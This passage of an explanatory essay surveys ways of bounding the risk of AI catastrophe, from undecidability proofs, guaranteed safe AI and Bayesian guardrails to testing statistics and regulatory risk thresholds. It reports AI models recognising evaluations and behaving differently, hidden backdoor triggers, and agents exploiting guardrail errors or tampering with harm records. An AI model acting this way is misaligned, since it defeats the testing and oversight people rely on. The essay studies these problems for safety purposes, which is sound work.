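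Nuclear engineers assess more complicated machines by breaking an accident down into smaller failures, estimating the chance of each and combining them. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study did this for a core meltdown, using failures such as a stuck valve or a power cut. The method requires engineers to know the possible failures in advance, which they don't for frontier AI, and Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error. One adaptation for AI traces paths from a system's abilities to possible harms and puts each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability. These bands may help a company decide what to fix first, but they depend on the assessors' judgment and are not upper bounds.

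The physicist Max Tegmark and his co-authors want AI developers to estimate the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), they call this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project. They repeat a story, which they describe as apocryphal, that Compton supported the first bomb test because he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000. The figure usually given in the story is three in a million.

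They hope to estimate the Compton constant by measuring how often a weaker AI system succeeds in supervising a stronger one, in tests more realistic than those available so far. The constant covers a single attempt at supervision, so the risk builds up over repeated attempts. With a 1 percent chance of failure each time, developers would have only about a 37 percent chance of keeping control through 100 independent attempts. They therefore also want to know how often the risk arises.

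The word "constant" is a little misleading, because the chance of losing control of AI depends on the system, the safeguards and the care people take, whereas nitrogen behaves the same whoever builds the bomb. An estimate for one company's model might not apply to a competitor's, or to the same company's next one.

However, it may be too much to ask for a number as well founded as the physicists'. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to use rough and disputed expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. The essay adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord's correction hardly matters at that level, since it might turn 10 percent into 10.001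 percent, but it becomes important when a developer claims that the risk is negligible.

### Why no program can check every program

AI systems are computer programs, and mathematicians can sometimes prove what a program will do. An ideal safety check would determine, for any AI system in any situation, whether it will cause harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no such check can exist.

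Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself finish, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

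1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has finished, carries out an action that harms people.
3. Running T does no harm by itself, because it happens in isolation. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and never does if T runs forever.
4. Ask the harm checker about HaltHarm. Its answer is also the answer to whether T halts.
5. Since no program can answer that question for every T and I, no harm checker can work for every program.

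For example, suppose T searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. HaltHarm is then dangerous only if such a number exists. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that none exists, so the harm checker would have to settle the conjecture to give an answer.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control program stops it whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. Such a program needs a harm checker. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it could harm people. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

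Roman Yampolskiy (2022) argues more broadly, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable even in principle, and that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. He thinks we can at best make AI safer, and that this isn't enough when human existence is at stake. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify a program as simple as one that plays noughts and crosses.

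Yampolskiy is right that failing to find a solution so far is no evidence that one exists. But he quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. "Not 100 percent safe" also describes both a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction and a system with a one-in-two chance. A proof that we can't be certain a system is safe leaves open whether someone could establish the lower figure.

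### Proofs about particular systems

Turing's result concerns a checker that has to be right about every program. A regulator could use a much weaker checker, one that may return "not proven", if developers run only the systems it has proved safe. It would reject some harmless systems, probably including HaltHarm with the Goldbach search, but it need never approve a dangerous one.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard containment is, but it also illustrates this reply. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. At the time of their paper, the record holder with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers couldn't tell whether about 40 other five-state programs would ever stop. In 2024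 an online group of amateurs and professionals settled the remaining cases and proved that the record holder was the busy beaver for that size, though the general problem remains undecidable.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system, and recommend building systems out of parts that already have proofs. An ordinary neural network is a promising start because it always stops after a fixed number of operations, so in principle one could test it on every possible input. But an input of only 1,000 bits, about as much as a short sentence, has roughly 10^301 possible values, which is too many to test. It would be easier to attach a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The combined system is then certain to satisfy the judge.

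When developers build an agent, they put the network in a loop, so it is no longer certain to stop. Melo and colleagues would guarantee that it stops by setting a hard limit on the number of steps. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is then writing the judge. It would have to predict what the agent's actions will cause, whereas a judge of text might check that a chatbot's answer contains no recipe for nerve gas.

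A proof that a system is safe may no longer hold once the system rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that someone might verify a single fixed system, but argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He argues that a second AI can't solve this problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs auditing. He concludes that only systems whose behavior no longer changes can have lasting certificates, and he regards such systems as narrow AI.

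Here too, a system could reject any change that lacks a proof of safety, though it would then reject many improvements. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, but the sacrifice may be worth making. Alfonseca and colleagues think it isn't. They say restricted programs can schedule trains but can't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They don't prove this, and the theory of computation can't settle how useful restricted AI would be.

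Some researchers want to restrict what a system can do, an idea known as Bounded AI. Such a system would be very good in one area and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Its builders would limit its effects inside and outside that area and make sure people can interrupt it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already comes close. The approach seems promising where the useful abilities differ from the dangerous ones, but it doesn't work where they are the same or where people understand the area too poorly to say which effects are safe. This lack of understanding rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, one of the things developers most want from advanced AI.

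### Describing the world and the harm

The most developed programme of this kind is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

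Some applications look within reach. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a given area or after a given time. In these cases, engineers can write down what the machine must not do. It is much harder to define what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice, because harm depends on what happens after someone follows the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler definition might match our judgment in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system starts searching for outputs that satisfy it.

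Dalrymple and colleagues answer the usual objection, that the world is too complicated to model, by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the AI provably behaves well in the model for n steps, then it behaves well in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The model would have to be very accurate for this bound to be useful over many steps, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per step lowers the guaranteed probability of good behavior to 37 percent after 1,000 steps.

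They also reply that an AI could carry out complicated plans to take over the world only if accurate world models were possible, so dangerous AI and adequate models should arrive together. I find this less convincing, because an AI might have an accurate model that no human can inspect, and a system can do great damage without predicting the consequences in detail. Their strongest reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If engineers can't model a system's effects well enough to verify it, they should be cautious about trusting an informal argument that it is safe.

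Ord's formula therefore still applies to a proof about an AI system. Even if the verifier is flawless, the world model or the specification may be wrong, and the chance of that limits how low the probability of catastrophe can be.

### A bound for each action

If a guardrail can check each action just before a system takes it, there may be no need to check everything the system might ever do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The derivation doesn't require knowing which theory of the world is true.

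They begin with a collection of theories, each of which predicts what the system will observe and how likely an action is to cause harm. Every theory starts with a prior weight, a measure of how plausible it is before any data come in. Theories that predict the data well gain weight and those that predict badly lose it. The result is the posterior weight:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data according to the theory

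where ∝ means "is proportional to", and the weights add up to 1. Suppose three theories started with equal weights and now stand as follows, with made-up numbers.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1 percent |
| B | 0.08 | 5 percent |
| C | 0.02 | 60 percent |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 1.7 percent, which is a reasonable best guess, but the action is far more dangerous if C is true. Using the highest prediction of any theory would be safe, but a single absurd theory could then block everything the system might do. Bengio and colleagues look for a cautious choice among the theories that are still plausible.

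They rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts. With α at 0.05, B stays because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98. C is dropped because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1, so the bound is 5 percent. With α at 0.01, C stays too and the bound rises to 60 percent. A guardrail that blocks any action with a bound above 10 percent would allow this action when α is 0.05 and forbid it when α is 0.01.

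According to the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is correct for every action at every time. This is because the data come from the true theory, so with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. Its weight then stays above α, and the true theory is always among those the guardrail uses. In the example each theory had a prior weight of one third, so α = 0.01 gives almost 97 percent confidence in the bound and α = 0.05 gives almost 85 percent.

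A second version of the result applies when the observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, which in the example is C. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The theory with the largest product must then predict at least as much harm as the true theory, so its prediction is an upper bound. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent that acts on the world keeps changing what it observes.

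In Ord's formula, δ is the chance that the argument fails, and 3 percent is enormous if the harm is extinction. If the true theory had a prior weight of one in a million, α has to be below 10^−12 to get δ down to one in a million. The guardrail would then have to consider theories with around a trillionth of the total weight, and for almost any action, at least one of those many theories would probably predict disaster.

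Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this tension in a small experiment. An agent chose up to 25 times among ten options with unknown rewards, and an explosion killed it if a reward exceeded a threshold. Its goal therefore conflicted with its safety, as a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety. When α was very small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while an α close to 1 let most actions through and the agent died often. A limit on the risk of each action also has to account for the number of actions, because the risk accumulates. If each action carried an independent 10 percent chance of harm, the chance of harm at least once in 25 actions would be 93 percent.

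A subtler difficulty is that the system may learn the wrong definition of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records harm. The two make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, so no amount of data from before then can show which is right. The cautious choice offers some protection, because a small enough α keeps both theories in the set. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

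The experiment had at most 1,024 theories, few enough for exact calculation. A theory of the real world would be far too large for that, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the weights and search for the cautious theory. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, is encouraged that more computing power would make the estimates more accurate, which would let safety improve along with capability. But a neural network makes errors, and an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. Nobody yet knows how to correct the bound for such errors, so for now it is proven only for an ideal reasoner, which engineers can at best approximate.

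### What a clean test record shows

Testing needs no theory of the world, which is a large part of its appeal. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent. For small p it works out as

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To show that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials, and a single failure along the way raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

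A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without anyone intervening probably fails less than once in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would pass that test 37 percent of the time. Even a bound of one failure per million uses can be too loose for a popular product, because it allows a thousand failures a day if people use the product a billion times a day.

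Testing safeguards separately can reduce the number of trials needed. If two safeguards each fail at most once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in a million. Testers then need only about 3,000 trials of each. But independence is hard to ensure, because two AI monitors that learned from similar data may well miss the same attack.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. People who want to misuse a system will look for inputs that the testers didn't think of. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways past its safeguards within a day. Someone could even plant a trigger in a model and hide it so well that testers would have practically no chance of finding it. Nobody can run a trial in which failure means human extinction. Testers therefore have to look for warning signs, such as deception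 or attempts to escape monitoring, and assume that a catastrophe would begin with those signs.

The rule fails if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose it behaves well whenever it detects a test, and otherwise acts just as it would in real use. If it detects 99 percent of the tests, 3 million clean trials count as only 30,000, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it detects all of them, its record will be clean however dangerous it is, so the record provides no evidence. Testers can't simply correct for this, because they don't know what share of tests a model detects.

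Models can already distinguish many tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had remarked that it might be being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated safety audit. The true rate of recognition may be higher, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such remarks, misaligned behaviour became more common in some of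 the tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had seen so many signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo had found no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but this was weak evidence of safety because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

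For ordinary failures, developers can avoid the problem of systems recognising tests by monitoring real use. Ord and colleagues suggest a similar check for rare disasters. If a risk estimate also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with what happens. This would help with AI if small failures and catastrophes have the same causes, but it would miss a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed in causing a catastrophe.

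## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

Even when an AI system can't be proven safe, someone has to decide how small the chance of catastrophe must be before a company may build it. Catastrophe here means human extinction, except where a survey or company policy defines it differently. Regulators in other dangerous industries made similar decisions decades ago and set numerical limits.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

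Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sorts risks into three bands. In the 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Risks between those levels are tolerable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year.

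ONR calls a risk tolerable if people are willing to live with it in return for some benefit, provided somebody controls it properly and keeps trying to reduce it. British law requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) in every band. They have to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

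Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 40 years it would save 0.36 lives on average. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £720,000, and a £3 million valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the operator would still have to fit it if the regulator considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeded ten times the benefit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution.

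Most of ONR's numbers are guidance for inspectors and have no legal force. A plant that exceeds the upper limit may keep running for a while if its operator has no practicable way to make it safer immediately. Inspectors then expect a plan, and they can shut the plant down.

American aviation regulators want each type of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. European guidance on the same requirement explains where the number came from. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. That suggested a target of one in 10 million hours for all such failures together. Regulators then assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The target for each condition is therefore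 one-hundredth of a total rate that aviation had more or less achieved already.

Few regulators have set a limit by systematically weighing costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and American nuclear regulators made a comparison with coal power.

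### From one power plant to everyone

A one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying is the same for an individual whether it comes from a reactor or from AI, but the expected number of deaths is very different. If 100,000 people live close enough to a reactor to face that risk, the reactor kills one of them every ten years on average. Among about 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction means 8,000 expected deaths a year. A limit meant for one plant's neighbours doesn't suit a danger that everyone faces at once.

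Regulators already treat large accidents more strictly than small ones. For accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 people or more, ONR puts the upper limit at 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower one at 1 in 10 million. Some regulators draw a whole curve, known as an F/N curve, which gives the highest tolerable frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. A simple version is

F = F₀ × (N₀/N)^k

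where F₀ is the limit for N₀ deaths and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When k is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. When k is 2, it must be a hundred times less likely.

ONR doesn't extend its limit to extinction. If we do, starting from 1 in 100,000 for 100 deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths is 1 in 8 trillion a year when k is 1, and about 1 in 640 billion billion when k is 2. Nobody could show that an AI developer had met either limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger, as Ord and colleagues pointed out about particle colliders.

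In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the long survival of the genus Homo to argue that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. An AI risk of one in a million a year would therefore be at least about as large as the risk from all natural causes combined.

In any case, regulators have not agreed on a curve to extend. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British regulators have called a frequency above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable when companies transport dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion a year. The limit evidently depends on the country and the industry as well as on the number of deaths.

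### Published estimates of AI catastrophe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a smaller project in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed.

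The table compares their median answers with the AI Futures Project's figure for a race at full speed. The last column shows each risk spread evenly over its period.

| Who, and when | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Estimate | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5 percent | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3 percent | 1 in 2,600 |
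| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38 percent | 1 in 20,000 |
| Worried group, 2023 | Extinction or collapse without recovery | To 2100 | 20 percent | 1 in 350 |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or collapse without recovery | To 2100 | 0.12 percent | 1 in 64,000 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover, if companies race | 18 months | 75 percent | 6 in 10 |

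Even the sceptics' estimate is about 16 times one in a million. It is also above ONR's upper limit for accidents that kill 100 people, although that limit applies to a single site and the estimates cover all AI developers together.

The estimates differ partly because the questions behind them differ. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent comes from a worked example and assumes that companies race. Survey respondents had to average over every future they thought possible, including those in which powerful AI arrives late or governments hold it back. Disempowerment is also a broader outcome than extinction.

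Researchers' estimates of AI risk depend too much on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about extinction or disempowerment from AI, with no deadline, the median answer was 5 percent. A different group, chosen at random, gave a median of 10 percent when asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than to happen at all. Many researchers probably don't have a firm number in mind.

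People also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached it in 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, which is a reason to distrust their low estimates of risk but doesn't show that the true risk is high.

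More discussion may not narrow the disagreement much. After eight weeks, the worried group had lowered its estimate only from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics had raised theirs from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The dispute was partly about timing. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which both saw a substantial chance of very bad outcomes. Nobody in either group could have a record of accurate forecasts about extinction.

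The AI Futures Project's proposed ceiling of 1 percent a month for each company allows a risk of about 11 percent a year, more than 10,000 times the upper limit that ONR, the nuclear regulator, sets for 100 deaths. The group suggests such a high ceiling because it is comparing it with a risk of 75 percent in an unrestrained race.

ONR allows short periods of heightened risk, for example while an operator repairs a plant. But it tells inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on the short duration or on averaging the risk over a longer time. They should also be wary of operators who keep extending the deadline. By this standard, an AI developer that defended a dangerous year or two as the way to a safe future would have to explain why the danger was necessary and how it would regain control if something went wrong.

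### What AI developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement. The companies could define their thresholds by estimates of risk, by a model's capabilities or in other ways, and most have used capabilities.

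Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, since revised), scored the policies that twelve companies had published after the summit. They rated each policy on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total.

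Of the twelve companies scored, Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that many of the gaps come from choice rather than a lack of ideas. Six other companies had made the Seoul commitments but hadn't published a policy.

No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and all scored below 25 percent on defining a tolerance. xAI names a harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but sets no tolerance for loss of control. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company says how likely such a harm can be before it is unacceptable,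 so outsiders can't tell whether a company would accept a 1 in 10 chance or stop at 1 in a million.

The total scores depend on judgment. Stelling and colleagues also assessed only what companies had written, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its policy indicates. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, which came third. But anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability. Policies also change quickly. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, and in February 2026 it published a new version without its promise to pause unilaterally.

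### Limits that inform a decision

Koessler and colleagues think developers should state how much risk they would accept, but shouldn't base their decisions on that number alone. In their example of a risk threshold, an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

A numerical limit on risk is useful even if estimates of the risk are poor. A company can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, and notice if it is spending heavily on the smaller one. It can also choose a cheaper or better safeguard, because the limit specifies a result and not a method. Once the company publishes the limit, other people can see if the company later weakens it.

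The main argument against strictly obeying a risk limit is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, partly because the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. A binding limit would also reward companies for low estimates. A company that wants to release a model could choose optimistic assumptions and present the result as science.

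Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps towards a biological attack, so that none of them can easily aim for a particular overall estimate. This helps against deliberate manipulation, but small biases still compound. If a plot has five steps and each assessor's probability is a fifth too low, the overall estimate is about a third of what it should be.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. A company could also estimate the risk directly before a major decision. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to run further tests or inform its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the company from going ahead. As estimates improve, the thresholds could have more influence on these decisions.

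A company can easily ignore a limit that only informs its decision, especially when a competitor is about to release something similar. The numerical risk targets set by ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, are mostly advisory too, but a plant's operator has to justify itself to inspectors who can shut the plant. For AI, an advisory limit will probably do little unless somebody outside the company has similar powers.

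### Numbers or red lines

Some people would rather forbid certain things outright. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of red lines to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons instead of trying to manage the risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar rule for AI. It says that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends this passage to developers.

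The case for red lines rests partly on the weaknesses of numerical risk scores. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. Some harms, such as human rights violations, may not fit on a numerical scale. A clear prohibition also leaves a company less room to argue.

People who prefer numerical limits reply that a limit stated in words often implies a number. A catastrophic risk is present whether its probability is 10 percent or 1 in 10 trillion. If NIST's rule applied in both cases, it would forbid nearly everything. If it applies only in the first, somebody has to choose a threshold between the two, and with vague wording, the company can choose it after seeing the results.

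A ban suits conduct that an inspector can check, such as giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons, and it needs no estimate of risk. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model is "too dangerous", and even a rough numerical estimate of its risk is more informative than that phrase. ONR combines both approaches. In addition to setting numerical limits, it expects operators to show that large or early releases of radiation are either physically impossible or extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence.

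### Added risk or total risk

A tolerance can apply to the total risk or only to the risk a new system adds. Criminals attacked computers long before AI, so attributing every attack to a model would make little sense. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to count the added risk, also called marginal risk, where a danger already exists. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

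Choosing what to compare a new system with is difficult. Companies have used the world without AI, their own previous model and their competitors' models as the baseline. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack is 1 percent a year without AI, and each new model is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the models already available. Thirty models could pass this test in turn and raise the yearly chance to 4 percent. Ziosi and colleagues report the worry that such moving baselines produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which nobody notices the total risk rising.

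Companies have a reasonable argument for considering what their competitors offer. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, withholding it may protect nobody and send customers to a less careful company. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed allowed weaker safeguards in this situation, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI's policy had a comparable clause.

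But if every company reasons like this, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If a regulator allowed all models together to add no more than 1 percentage point to the risk of attack, the companies in the example would use up the allowance after ten releases. The regulator would have to decide how to divide the allowance, which is politically awkward, but it would at least be keeping track of the total added risk. The problem hardly arises for an AI takeover, because that risk didn't exist before AI, so all of it is added risk.

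### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt (2023) defend a stronger version. They argue that companies should have to prove their AI is safe before they deploy it, and that merely probabilistic confidence isn't enough when the stakes are so high.

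The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle defeat themselves, because precautions have risks too. A ban on advanced AI might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and nobody can prove that it won't. Defenders of precaution reply that the two mistakes are unequal, because a society that waits too long can still change its mind, while extinction is permanent. This is a good reason to lean towards caution, though the harm that waiting does to people who die in the meantime is also permanent.

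The demand for certainty is harder to defend, because no power station or aircraft could meet it. Yampolskiy and Hunt think nobody can control a superintelligence, so their standard of proof amounts to a ban on building one.

A regulator can put the burden of proof on companies without demanding certainty. Nuclear operators already have to show that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and an AI developer could likewise have to show that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated level. Critics might call this a ban in disguise, because nobody can yet estimate that chance well enough, and they may be right about the most capable systems. But the opposite rule, that development continues until somebody proves it dangerous, would allow almost everything for the same reason, and the burden of proof would fall on people who know much less about the models than the developers do.

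### Who may consent for everyone

People tolerate more risk when they choose it. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with similar benefits. The exact ratio is doubtful, but most people would agree that a mountaineer may take chances with her own life that she may not take with a stranger's. Nearly everyone exposed to a risk of extinction from AI would be exposed by someone else's choice.

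One could argue that nobody may impose such a risk without everyone's consent. The usual objection is that this would give each person a veto over every airport and power station, and governments routinely expose people to small risks without asking each of them. But governments answer to most of the people they put at risk and can compensate anyone who is injured. An AI company doesn't answer to the public in this way, and no one could compensate the victims of extinction. No one can ask future generations for their consent either, though they would lose the chance to exist.

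Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that companies had sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the level, and mention public consultation as one way to involve others. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic accidents are allowed to happen.

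Even a national regulator represents only its own citizens, and a US regulator would represent only about 4 percent of humanity. An international agreement would have a better claim to represent everyone, but governments could take years to negotiate one, and a country that didn't join could still build dangerous systems. Meanwhile, companies that build AI without stating a numerical risk limit are already choosing a level of risk for everyone else.

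## Weighing benefits against risk to decide how much AI to build

How much risk people should tolerate depends partly on what they get in return. Hardly anyone would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction for a slightly better chatbot, but many people might accept it for a cure for cancer. Several economists have measured the gains and the danger on a single scale to calculate how much AI a society should want. Catastrophe here means human extinction, though some of the models also count other losses that are equally complete and permanent.

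### A machine that brings growth and danger

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), imagines a society that can run a very powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability d of killing everyone. After T years the society switches the AI off, and the survivors keep their higher consumption forever. (To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, so T really measures how heavily people use the AI.)

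Let c be consumption per person, starting at c₀, and let u(c) be the wellbeing from a year of life at that level, with death counted as zero. Society chooses T to maximise

e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

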